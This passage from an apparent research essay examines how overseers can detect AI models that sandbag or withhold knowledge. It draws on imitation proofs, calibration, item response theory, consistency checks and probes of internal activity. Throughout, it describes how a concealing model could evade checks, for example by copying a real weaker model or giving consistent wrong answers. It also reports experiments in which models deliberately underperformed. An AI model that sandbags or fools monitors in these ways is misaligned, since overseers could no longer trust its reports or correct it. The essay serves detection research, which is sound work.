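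The concealing model passes because each of its classes lies inside one of the judge's. Its class for an input therefore determines the judge's class, and it can reply as a model with only the judge's classes would. The same construction lets it copy any coarser model exactly, so no evaluator of behaviour can distinguish the copy from the original, however finely that evaluator distinguishes inputs.

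Misreaders do not have this option, because a model that cannot tell two inputs apart gives both the same reply. If no single reply is acceptable for both, the model fails on at least one of them, whatever its strategy.

Mahran also proves that the echo test is the most demanding test of its kind. A model can pass it on every input if and only if it is at least as sharp as the evaluator, and any model that sharp can distinguish inputs well enough to pass every other test the evaluator can grade, provided each question has an acceptable answer. So a harder test from the same evaluator would reveal nothing more about what the model can tell apart.

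Suppose the judge now treats failure as a sign of concealment. It then flags both misreaders and clears the concealing model. An overseer who tested this judge only on concealing models might miss the problem, because clumsy concealers sometimes fail. Testing it on weak but honest models too would expose the error.

Adding a second judge that reads the reasoning raises the standard a model must meet to pass, but the two judges still can't distinguish concealment from weakness. A concealing model that keeps replying with valid solutions now fails on all ten flawed ones, and so does the honest peer, which cannot see the reasoning.

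In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five versions of an open model. Two of them underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers confirm the hidden ability. A second team spent up to 160 person-hours looking for the sandbaggers, mostly by reading transcripts and varying prompts, with a weaker model known to be benign for comparison. The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and flagged all three honest models.

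The first team had planted odd habits in the honest models, such as overusing double negatives, so the false alarms are not a clean case of weakness mistaken for concealment. The missed sandbagger fits the theorem better, since Taylor and colleagues found that sandbaggers were harder to detect when they were trained to copy the outputs of a real weaker model than when their training started from instructions to do badly.

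### Claiming to know more and claiming to know less

If a model says it can tell a flawed program from the patched version, the overseer can test this by sending both in random order and asking whether each is flawed. A model that sees no difference and gives the same answer for both is wrong about one of them. If it instead guesses, calling a program flawed with probability $\lambda$ whichever version it sees, it is right about both with probability $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, which is at most a quarter. Its chance of getting everything right over $m$ repetitions is at most $4^{-m}$, which is less than one in a thousand for five repetitions.

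If the model instead says that it sees no difference between the two programs, and answers accordingly, it behaves like a model that really sees none, so no test of its behaviour can prove the claim false. An overseer who hears "I can't do that" learns nothing beyond what testing would show.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds an economic theory on the same asymmetry. It treats an ability as a certificate that its holder can withhold but cannot forge, so a more capable model can pass for a less capable one but not the reverse. The paper assumes this about evaluations, whereas Mahran derives it from what agents can perceive.

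### Where the theory stops

Mahran's classes are exact, so a model either separates two inputs or doesn't. The 90% verdict fits this badly because it separates flawed programs from sound ones only most of the time. The theory handles random replies by counting the random seed as part of the input, and it leaves graded perception as an open problem. (The argument from $\mu=\nu$ uses probabilities throughout, so it doesn't have this limitation.) The theory also excludes memory by requiring that the same input always get the same reply, so it doesn't cover an agent that keeps notes or changes its approach during a conversation.

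Language models add a further difficulty because they can copy their prompts. A model that can repeat any input word for word counts as distinguishing every input from every other, and it passes the echo test without understanding anything. Its wrong answers come from a lack of competence, not a failure of perception, so the half of the theory that detects coarse models is of little use here.

The theorem's most important omission for an overseer is how difficult imitation is. The theorem shows that a perfect imitation exists, but not that the model can find it, compute it or keep it up over thousands of questions. To imitate a weaker model, the concealing model needs accurate knowledge of the errors that the weaker model makes.

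Current models often fail at this. In an experiment Mahran discusses, Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) asked models to underperform while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. Among the attempts that lowered the score as intended, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models didn't know about it. It approved 16–36% when they knew about it and tried to hide the underperformance, so it still caught most of these attempts. A failed imitation doesn't prove concealment by itself, because some other honest model would behave the same way, but that model may be much less plausible.

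### Calibration does not reveal lost detail

When a model attaches probabilities to its reports, an overseer can check whether they are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 70% of the programs given a 70% chance of a flaw have one. But a model can be well calibrated and still withhold what it knows. *On Comparing Probability Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1983) gives the example of a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless to anyone who already knows the climate.

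This forecaster lacks *refinement*. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if adding noise to the first one's forecasts can reproduce the other's. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that, for calibrated forecasters, refinement is the same as the Blackwell order. Roughly, more refined forecasts lie closer to 0 and 1.

A concealing model stays calibrated if it adjusts its stated confidence to match the accuracy of its garbled reports. If it could have given verdicts with 90% confidence but flips a quarter of them, 70% of its reports will be correct, so it is calibrated when it states 70%. The selective model can also stay calibrated by attaching 90% to its warnings and 37% to everything else.

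The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, shows where the lost detail goes. Lower scores are better. Let $R$ be the stated probability and $S$ the outcome, 1 for a flaw and 0 for none. Let $C$ be the actual frequency of flaws among programs given that probability, and $P$ the chance of a flaw given the internal signal. Then

$$E[(R-S)^2]=\underbrace{E[(R-C)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}}+\underbrace{E[(C-P)^2]}_{\text{detail lost}}+\underbrace{E[P(1-P)]}_{\text{left uncertain by the signal}}$$

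*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) derives a split of this kind for a wide family of scores. In its example of calibration without information, the true chances are 90% and 10%, the same as the chances after the model's verdict in the flaw example.

| Model | Stated chance of a flaw | Miscalibration | Detail lost | Left uncertain by the signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% verdict, reported in full | 90% or 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
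| 90% verdict, flipped one time in four | 70% or 30% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 70% verdict, reported in full | 70% or 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% verdict, always states 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The overseer can measure the total and the miscalibration, but cannot divide the remaining 0.21 into lost detail and honest uncertainty without $P$, which only the model has.

Good calibration isn't evidence of knowledge either. Foster and Hart (2022) point out that a forecaster can always make the calibration error as small as they like, and recommend judging expertise by the Brier score, which also rewards refinement. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) reviews related results showing that, under strict requirements, no test can separate an expert who knows the true probabilities from an uninformed person who is trying to pass. Weaker requirements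 or added structure make such a test possible. So a claim to know more is easy to refute when it concerns two specific programs, but much harder to refute when it consists of probabilities.

Comparing two forecasters is easier than judging one alone. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) develops a measure of how much more useful one predictor is than another, which works even if they are miscalibrated. But the measure requires both sets of predictions, and the overseer doesn't have the concealing model's private predictions.

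### Matching the expected number of warnings

An overseer who knows that about half of all programs contain flaws might check that the model flags about half. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) shows what such a check misses. In its example, 30% of a dealer's used cars are good and 70% are bad, and a buyer will buy a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The dealer promises to pass every good car and three sevenths of the bad ones. Under this policy, 60% of the cars pass and half of those are good, so the buyer buys any car that passes.

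The buyer can see how many cars pass but not how the dealer grades them, so the dealer can fail every good car and pass the same number of bad ones in their place. The pass rate stays at 60%, but every car that passes is now bad. The dealer gets 2 from a sale, 1 from keeping a good car and nothing from keeping a bad one, so the swap raises the dealer's average payoff per car from 1.2 to 1.5. A buyer who expects the swap will buy nothing.

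In the flaw example, a model that reports its verdicts unchanged, one that flips a quarter of them and one that flips them all each flag exactly half of the programs. The selective model flags only a quarter, so the check would catch it. But it could reach the expected half by also flagging half of the programs it believes to be sound, and its reports would then carry no information.

The overseer can expose the model that fills a quota by changing the proportion of flawed programs. In a batch where 80% of the programs have flaws, a model that reports its 90%-accurate verdict flags 74%, while the quota-filling model still flags 50%. The honestly weak model and the model that flips a quarter of its verdicts both flag 62%. Changing the proportion can't distinguish these two, because it only measures the report's table again, and they share the same table.

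Whether a sender benefits from tampering depends on its payoffs. In another of Lin and Liu's examples, a school grades students for an employer, with the same proportions and the same grading policy. Placing a strong student is worth 2 to the school and placing a weak one is worth 1. Swapping strong students for weak ones would lower the school's average payoff from 0.9 to 0.6, so the employer can trust the grades. The grade frequencies would be the same with or without the swap, so the employer's confidence comes from knowing what the school wants.

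### A reporter that says what the overseer would believe

A model can withhold information without any motive, because of how developers trained it to answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the AI's prediction model must represent this somewhere to predict the picture. Developers add a second component, the *reporter*, that answers questions using the prediction model's internal calculations. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer.

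Two different reporters do equally well in that training. A *direct translator* works out what the prediction model has inferred and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. The person is right in all the training cases, so the two reporters give identical answers and training favours neither. If the person did make a mistake, training would favour the simulator, which would reproduce it.

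When a plan fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe. A code reviewer trained on programs its overseers could check might likewise learn to report only the flaws they would have found. Such a report is a garbling of what the overseers can already see, so it adds no information, however much the model has worked out.

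One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the prediction model's internal state, since a simulator ignores most of that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that a person would find plausible. Its answers then vary as much as the reward requires but still don't convey what the model knows.

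### Assumptions that break the tie

To tell the concealing model from the honestly weak one, an overseer needs evidence that would differ between them. One kind is a *floor*, a proven lower bound on what the model knows, obtained from something other than the report under test. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) suggests another, which is behaviour under different degrees of observation. A deceptive system changes its behaviour when it believes it is unobserved, while a confused one pursues the wrong goal whether or not anyone is watching.

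*Propensities Please* (2026) varies a model's beliefs for a similar reason. According to the paper, sandbagging is hard to detect because a model's score must be compared with its true ability, which may be unknown. The researchers therefore give the model harmless data-analysis questions, with a note presenting them as part of a fictional dangerous-capability evaluation. They then train the model further on synthetic documents to strengthen its belief in the note, and check whether its score falls. The score before this training serves as a lower bound on the model's ability. A fall shows that the model is disposed to sandbag, but not that it has done so on any real test.

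Looking inside the model assumes the missing information is there in a form a tool can read. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes vary in performance between models and generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another. A probe may also treat two different internal states as the same, so finding nothing doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

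A more basic obstacle may be that no efficient procedure can always tell apart two different causes of the same output. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines this possibility. Its hardest example is Fermat's test for prime numbers, which checks whether $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Every prime passes for every $a$, but so do some composite numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, for different reasons. Better tests exist, but someone who knew only Fermat's test would have no obvious way to derive them. The post gives about a 20% chance that some general guarantee is both true and strong enough to rule out tampered sensors.

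Adding noise to a model or retraining it creates a different model, to which the imitation theorem doesn't apply. The overseer must then assume that the change will disrupt concealment before it disrupts skill. Mahran expects this because the trigger for concealment takes up a small share of the input or the weights, while the skill draws on most of them. On a hard task, though, the skill may break first. Retraining can also teach a model things it didn't know, and Taylor and colleagues found that it sometimes raised the scores of honest models. An overseer who only wants to recover what the model knows, without proving that it withheld anything, has an easier problem. Finke and colleagues study this problem, taking the suspicion of sandbagging as given.

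Mahran works out how much an independent record limits what a model can hide. If a model controls one source of evidence and leaves the others undisturbed, and an overseer checks them all for consistency, the model can pass off one situation as another only if every source outside its control would provide the same evidence in both. A system log may therefore prove that a scanner opened and ran a file, but still leave the scanner free to misstate what it concluded.

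A second informed reporter is useful only if the two cannot copy each other. Babichenko proves that some scoring rule can identify the better informed of two agents when they choose simultaneously, but in general no such rule exists when one agent sees the other's choice before choosing.

If an overseer knows an agent's incentives, the frequencies of the agent's actions can be enough to set a lower bound on what it knows. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2024) characterises which frequencies of actions are consistent with given payoffs and prior odds. Suppose half of all programs are flawed, and an AI agent has the payoffs of the earlier release decision, so it releases a program only if it thinks the chance of a flaw is at most 20%. If it releases half of all programs, at most a fifth of those are flawed, so it has correctly released or withheld at least 80% of all programs.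 The overseer can conclude this without inspecting any program, but only if the agent's beliefs are accurate and its payoffs are as assumed.

Statistical tests of behaviour need a known honest baseline. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) lists among earlier proposals a likelihood-ratio test on sequences of answers, which nobody had yet tried in an experiment. This test divides the probability of the answers if the AI is sandbagging by their probability if it is honest, so it requires an estimate of how likely an honest AI would be to give those answers.

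| Assumption | What it permits | What would falsify it | Section that carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A floor from other behaviour | Comparing a report with what the same model shows elsewhere, including in its other answers | The other task was easier, gave a hint or allowed more time to think | Looking for withheld knowledge in the pattern of answers |
| Readable internals | Finding information in the model's activity that its report lacks | The tool misses information in models known to hold it, or finds information the model cannot use | Reading the model's internal activity for information the report leaves out |
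| A change that removes concealment before skill | Treating a rise in score after noise or brief retraining as a sign of withheld ability | Honest models gain as much, or known concealers gain nothing | Retraining or perturbing the model to recover withheld ability |
| An independent record | Listing what a full report would have mentioned | The model can write, alter or steer the record | Checking a report for omissions against records the model does not control |
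| A second informed reporter | Using one report to find gaps in another | The reporters share blind spots, copy each other or collude | Comparing reports from several models on the same material |
| Known incentives | Inferring knowledge from choices, and setting rewards that make full reporting worthwhile | The model's choices depart from what the assumed payoffs predict | Designing rules under which withholding does not pay |
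| A known honest baseline | Calculating how often an honest model would look this suspicious | New honest models look suspicious more often than the baseline predicts | Measuring how often a detector is wrong and stating what an audit shows |

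## Looking for withheld knowledge in the pattern of answers

An overseer who sees only a model's answers can still establish a minimum for what the model knows. Some behaviour is very unlikely without a particular piece of knowledge, so a model that behaves that way probably has that knowledge, whatever it reports when asked directly.

### Scores below chance

Suppose a model gets 12 out of 100 four-option questions right. A model that guessed would average 25, and its chance of getting 12 or fewer is

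$$\sum_{k=0}^{12}\binom{100}{k}(0.25)^k(0.75)^{100-k}\approx 0.0010$$

Guessing is therefore a poor explanation. To do this badly, the model needs some information about which answers are right.

How much knowledge a model needs to score below chance depends on the number of options. With two options, avoiding the right answer takes as much knowledge as choosing it, so a model that is right 12% of the time could be right 88% of the time by reversing its answers. With four options, the model only has to recognise one wrong option and pick it. If it does that on 52 questions out of 100 and guesses on the other 48, it will get 12 right on average. If it tried its best, it would guess among the other three options on those 52 questions and score about 29. A model that knew 52 answers outright and avoided them would also get 12, though it could have scored 64. Because both models get the same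 score, a 12% result only establishes that the model could have scored at least about 29%, or 27% if we allow for sampling error at 95% confidence.

The calculation assumes that the overseer shuffles the options. Otherwise, a model that always picks A will score 12 if A is right 12 times. On trick questions, an honest model that has absorbed a popular misconception can also score below chance. Its answers carry information about the truth, as inverted verdicts do, but the model isn't withholding anything. An overseer who tests many models or subjects also needs a stricter cutoff, because a few guessers will score very low by chance.

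The test comes from forensic neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to detect people who feign memory loss or other impairments. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) notes that even people who fake impairment seldom score below chance, so clinicians combine several tests. Most clinical versions offer two answer options, the format in which a below-chance score is the strongest evidence of withheld knowledge.

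### Small models told to underperform

In April 2026, Cacioli tested the idea on three small open models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions per subject in physics, law, psychology and economics under each of four sets of instructions, for a total of 24,000 answers. When told to underperform, no model scored significantly below the 10% chance rate in any subject. The lowest score was Llama's 15.6% in law, compared with 26.4% when it answered normally.

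Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to fail, giving the same answer as before to 61–89% of the questions in each subject. Llama followed it, but did so by favouring the middle of the list, choosing E for 32% of questions and F for 26%. With the instruction, its score on physics questions where E was correct rose by 33 percentage points.

Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when the instruction was specific. When told to pick the option least likely to be correct, they scored 2–5% in three subjects but stayed near chance in law. Llama remained above chance in all four subjects. The wording of the original instruction may have mattered, because it also told the models to perform like a much weaker model. A very weak model scores at chance, so a model that followed that instruction perfectly would not score below chance.

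The options had a fixed order in that study, so Llama's preference for E and F might have come from how the benchmark arranges its answers. Cacioli checked this in a second study the same month, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*. The same three models answered the same 2,000 questions, both honestly and under the instruction to underperform. They did this with the options in their original order and again after a rotation, giving another 24,000 answers. Only Llama clearly underperformed, with its accuracy falling from 38.0% to 21.7% in the original order. It chose E for 51% of questions before the rotation and 50% after it, although the rotation had put a different option there every time. After the rotation, it got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

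The pattern was weaker for individual questions. Llama picked the same letter before and after the rotation only 37% of the time, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for confirming that it was choosing answers by position.

A score below chance would still be strong evidence of knowledge, but Llama lost more than two fifths of its accuracy without triggering the test. A model's preference for certain answer positions can also cause false alarms if the overseer doesn't shuffle the options. An overseer who happened to use only questions whose correct answer was A would have seen Llama score less than half the chance rate and concluded that it was avoiding right answers.

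An overseer can look for a preference for certain answer positions. Cacioli measures how evenly a model spreads its answers over the ten letters, on a scale from 0 (always the same letter) to 1 (perfectly even). Llama's figure fell from 0.972 to 0.681. The drop shows that Llama changed how it chose answers, but it doesn't set a minimum for what Llama knew, since a model that knew nothing could also favour E. Llama's remaining sensitivity to content does set one. It chose E 72% of the time when E was right, which implies about 47% when E was wrong, so it was still using some knowledge of the answers. The evenness measure also has an unknown false-alarm rate, and a model that selected wrong answers by their content would show no position preference.

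### The same knowledge in two tasks

An overseer can often establish a higher lower bound on what a model knows by comparing its performance on two tasks that depend on the same fact. Suppose a model receives 200 programs, half of them flawed, and must decide which ones to patch. It decides correctly for 180. In a fresh conversation, the overseer asks whether each program contains a flaw, and the model answers correctly for 140.

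Suppose the model flips a quarter of its verdicts at random when asked directly. It will then answer wrongly on about 45 of the 180 programs it sorted correctly, and correctly on about 5 of the 20 it sorted wrongly. If the model were equally accurate at both tasks, each of these 50 disagreements would be as likely to favour one task as the other, and a split at least as lopsided as 45 to 5 in favour of sorting would have a probability of about two in a billion. Even for 60 to 20, the least lopsided split consistent with the two scores, the probability would be below one in 100,000.

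The sorting task sets a floor of 90%, or about 86% at 95% confidence, so a lack of information about the programs does not explain the 70% score. For this to count as evidence of withholding, though, the overseer has to keep three conditions the same in both tasks:

- The inputs. If the model could run the programs while sorting them but only read them when questioned, it had more information the first time.
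- The reasoning budget. A quick answer may be worse for honest reasons, as in Calderon and colleagues' recall tests.
- The format. Picking the flawed program out of a pair is easier than judging one program alone. If the model's evidence varies in the usual bell-curve way, 90% accuracy on pairs corresponds to only 82% on single programs.

Format is the hardest of these to match exactly, because two tasks with the same format are nearly the same task. The overseer can give both tasks to models that have no reason to conceal anything and measure the gap in their results.

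### What economists infer from choices

Economists face a similar problem because they cannot observe what information people have, and one solution is to treat choices as a signal. If the model patches 90% of flawed programs and 10% of sound ones, those rates define a channel from the program's state to the model's action. The model's choices can depend on that state only through its internal signal, so the choice channel is a garbling of the signal channel. Caplin and Dean prove this in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* by writing out the garbling table, which lists the chance of each action after each signal. (They merge actions that imply the same odds on the state.) By Blackwell's theorem, the signal is then at least as useful as the choices for every decision. This step holds even if the choices were poor or the overseer doesn't know the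 model's objective.

A separate test is whether someone has used their information well. *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (2015) shows that a person who does so can never gain by replacing every instance of one action with another. The model with 12 right answers out of 100 fails this test. If its wrong answers were spread evenly, changing every A to B, every B to C and so on would raise its score to about 29. The concealing model passes. When it reports a flaw, there is one 70% of the time, so reporting "no flaw" in all those cases would make it less accurate. The overseer needs a second task to catch this model.

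Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, extend the test across tasks. If people choose from a fixed set of ways to gather information, so that ability limits them but effort doesn't, they should never do better in one task by using the information they gathered in another. So when two states are equally likely and only right answers earn a reward, these people's accuracy must be the same whatever the size of the reward. A model with 90% accuracy in one such task and 70% in another violates this condition.

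People with nothing to hide violate it too. In one experiment that Caplin and colleagues reanalyse, participants saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. They were right 67% of the time when a correct answer earned 5 points and 71% when it earned 40. With 71% accuracy on the 5-point task, they would have averaged 3.55 points instead of 3.34, so they weren't using all the information they could have had. They probably looked harder when more was at stake. Caplin and colleagues found the same violation when people identified shapes and counted balls, but no strong evidence of it when they judged angles, where extra effort may not help.

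A weaker condition from Caplin and Dean's work allows for effort. It requires that exchanging the information used in different tasks would not raise the total reward. In the ball experiment, the exchange would gain 0.21 points in the low-reward task but lose 1.6 in the high-reward one, so effort can explain the results. For the 200 programs, effort can explain the drop from 90% to 70% if the model gives accuracy at least as much weight when sorting as when answering directly, but not if it gives accuracy more weight when answering directly. It is hard to know how much weight a model gives accuracy in each task.

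Caplin and colleagues also report that a machine-learning system trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays failed the fixed-information test and passed the weaker one. An overseer should therefore expect some uneven accuracy from honest systems. Caplin and Martin (2021), in *Comparison of Decisions under Unknown Experiments*, give a condition under which an observer can prove from decisions alone that one source of information is worth more than another. Their comparison assumes that both sets of decisions make good use of the information behind them, but an overseer who suspects a model of concealing knowledge can't assume this about its report.

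### Asking the same question differently

The two tasks can also be two versions of one question. *Playing Dumb*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used biosecurity questions written both as a formal test would phrase them and as a casual user would. Three frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were given 200 questions per trial and told to answer wrongly only if a question looked like a test of their abilities. Accuracy was at least 50% lower on the formal versions. Without the instruction, accuracy was nearly the same on both versions, so the formal wording itself was not much harder. The comparison excluded questions the models refused to answer, which could distort it if a model refused different questions in the two versions.

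An overseer can also look for inconsistency without knowing the right answers. *Same Question, Different Lies* proposes asking several paraphrases of a question, converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaging the distances between the lists. The method assumes that a model that lacks an ability will make consistent errors, while the answers of one that is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) will vary more because it has to choose how to fail each time. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, this method caught 67% of sandbagging with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

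In the flaw example, a careless concealing model tosses a new coin every time the overseer asks about a program. The overseer can recover some of the withheld knowledge by asking five times and taking the majority answer, which is right 82% of the time, although each answer is right only 70% of the time. A more careful model would make the coin toss depend on the program, so that it gave the same wrong answer to every paraphrase of the question.

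Honest models give inconsistent answers too. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) assumes nearly the opposite, that a model's answers are stable when it has good support for them, and finds across six benchmarks and 16 main models that stable answers are more often correct. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tested eighteen frontier models and found that they often contradict themselves, for example by accepting a conditional statement and denying its logical equivalent. So an honest model's answers may vary most where it knows least, which is also where an overseer would suspect sandbagging. A large accuracy gap that appears only when a question looks like a test is better evidence of sandbagging than inconsistency alone.

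### Which questions the model gets wrong

Weak models tend to fail hard questions before easy ones, so a model that fails at random will miss too many easy ones for its total score. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard yes-or-no questions. An honestly weak model gets 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, for a total of 70. A stronger model could get 98% and 82%, but it flips a quarter of its answers and gets 74% and 66%, also a total of 70. The stronger model misses 13 easy questions, while the weak one misses 5. The weak model would miss 13 or more only about once in a thousand tests.

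Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes this comparison for questions of many difficulties. It estimates each question's difficulty $b$ and how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, $a$. A test-taker with ability $\theta$ then answers correctly with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A *person-fit* statistic compares the log-probability $\ell$ of someone's actual answers with what we would expect at their estimated ability:

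$$l_z=\frac{\ell-E[\ell]}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell)}$$

A large negative $l_z$ means the pattern is unlikely for anyone with that ability. If we take the weak model's success rates as the expected ones, the stronger model that flips its answers has an $l_z$ of about −3.8.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted this kind of model to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They then told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, and checked whether person-fit could detect the change on 196 harmful requests. With a cutoff that also flagged 10% of ordinary models, person-fit caught 80–100% of runs in which a model became cautious only in one category of harm or after a trigger phrase. It caught fewer of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks much like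 one that really is more cautious. The rate for those runs was 18–20% under two wordings of the instruction and 70% under a third.

Comparing each model with its own past results caught 84% of those uniform runs, and the two methods together caught 94–97% of runs of every kind. The comparison requires a trustworthy record of those past results. The experiment also counted a safe response as the correct one, so the models were hiding their willingness to help with harmful requests rather than their knowledge. Detection rates may differ for tests of knowledge, where honest models may also have unusual patterns of right and wrong answers. For instance, a model trained mostly on code might solve hard programming problems and fail easy history questions.

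### Copying a real weaker model

A concealing model that copies a real weaker model passes all three checks. It scores at or above chance if the weaker model does. It sorts programs no better than it answers questions about them, so comparing the two tasks shows no gap. Its errors fall on the hard questions because the weaker model's errors do. If it also copies the weaker model's letter choices, a check for position preferences won't reveal the concealment either. This is a practical consequence of Mahran's proof that behaviour cannot expose an exact imitation.

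An AI that imitates a less capable one has to keep up the imitation on every task that depends on the hidden knowledge, including tasks that don't look like tests. A scanner that pretends to be 70% accurate must also patch the wrong programs when it does maintenance work. Otherwise, its work shows the overseer that it is more accurate than it claimed. But if it does patch the wrong programs, it loses the benefit of its knowledge. The overseer therefore learns more from ordinary work than from another exam.

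### Does obedience tell us anything about strategy?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers told to underperform, and the ones Cacioli tested were small. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) object that such experiments may show only that models follow instructions. They compare research on scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with people's) to 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which trainers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. A model that underperformed for its own reasons might choose which questions to fail, and how many, far more carefully than one following a single sentence in a prompt.

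The objection is correct about how often models withhold knowledge, which these experiments don't measure. They measure whether a detector works when a model does withhold. *White Box Control at UK AISI* makes a similar distinction. To sandbag effectively, a model must underperform by a plausible amount and recognise when to do so. Prompted experiments study only one aspect of what might make sandbagging detectable.

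Some conclusions carry over. A floor depends on what the model demonstrably knows, whatever its reason for reporting less, and researchers can measure false alarms on honest models without a realistic sandbagger. But the detection rates may not transfer, and they could be too high or too low. A strategic model might evade the person-fit test that caught most of the selective runs. Cacioli also notes that larger models might choose wrong answers by their content, which would make below-chance scores more likely than in the small models.

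Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than it did without the warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. This behavior falls between obedience and strategy because the researchers didn't tell the model to fail, but they supplied both its goal and its reason for failing.

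## Reading the model's internal activity for information the report leaves out

If a model conceals what it knows by perfectly imitating a real weaker model, its answers won't reveal the concealment. But it still has to compute those answers, and an overseer who can run the model on their own machines can record the computation. At every layer, a language model represents each word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers call the model's *activity* or hidden state. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that this activity can reveal knowledge the model doesn't express, which a monitor that sees only text would miss.

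### From recorded activity to a floor

Suppose the overseer has 2,000 programs and already knows which ones are flawed. The model reviews each program, and the overseer records its activity $h$ at one layer, just before the answer begins. The usual probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $\hat p$ is high for flawed programs and low for sound ones. Suppose the overseer then tests the probe on 200 new programs, half of them flawed, and it classifies 170 correctly, while the model's own reports are correct for 140. The probe's output is a garbling of the activity, so the activity supports at least 85% accuracy, or at least about 80% at 95% confidence. The probe's output carries 0.39 bits of information about whether a program is flawed, and the report carries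 0.12. The difference of 0.27 bits is an estimate of how much the report leaves out.

Subtracting the report's information from the probe's can miss a loss entirely. The selective model warns about 45% of flawed programs and 5% of sound ones. Suppose a probe responds only to the suspicions that model doesn't report. The probe fires at the same rates, so it and the report each carry 0.17 bits and the difference is zero. But together they reconstruct the model's verdict, which carries 0.53 bits, so the probe adds 0.36 bits to the report. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) solve this by training one probe on a baseline, which for an overseer is the report, and another on the baseline plus the model's internal activity, then comparing the two.

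### The input already contains the answer

The excess is evidence about the model only if the model itself found the flaw. The data-processing inequality can't establish this, because it shows only that the activity, which the model computes from the source code, contains no more information about the flaw than the code does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves that the activity also contains no less if different inputs always produce different activity. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that they do for transformer language models under certain conditions, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) reports that GPT-2 meets all of them.

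If the code determines whether it has a flaw, the internal activity of any such model that reads the code contains that full bit of information, even when the model is honest but too weak to notice the flaw. A sufficiently powerful probe could reconstruct the code from the activity, review it, and find flaws the model never noticed.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a similar puzzle about encrypted messages. An intercepted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as its decrypted text does, but it is useless to someone who can't break the cipher. Their solution is to specify a set $\mathcal V$ of prediction rules that the reader may use, and to measure uncertainty by the best rule in that set:

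$$H_{\mathcal V}(S\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}E\big[-\log_2 f[X](S)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to S)=H_{\mathcal V}(S\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(S\mid X)$$

Here $\varnothing$ means the reader sees nothing. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, this *usable information* is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only weighted sums like the probe above, it is the information a linear probe can extract.

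Processing can increase usable information. Suppose a program has two settings, $a$ and $b$, each equal to 1 when on and 0 when off, with all four combinations equally common. The program is flawed when exactly one setting is on. The two settings carry one bit about the flaw, but a linear probe given only $a$ and $b$ can do no better than put the probability of a flaw at 50% every time, so the usable information is zero. If the model also computes and stores the product $ab$, the same probe can recover the whole bit, because the flaw equals $a+b-2ab$, which is a weighted sum. The mutual information with the flaw is one bit both before and after this step. The usable information rises because the model did the multiplication, and the overseer wants to detect this kind of work.

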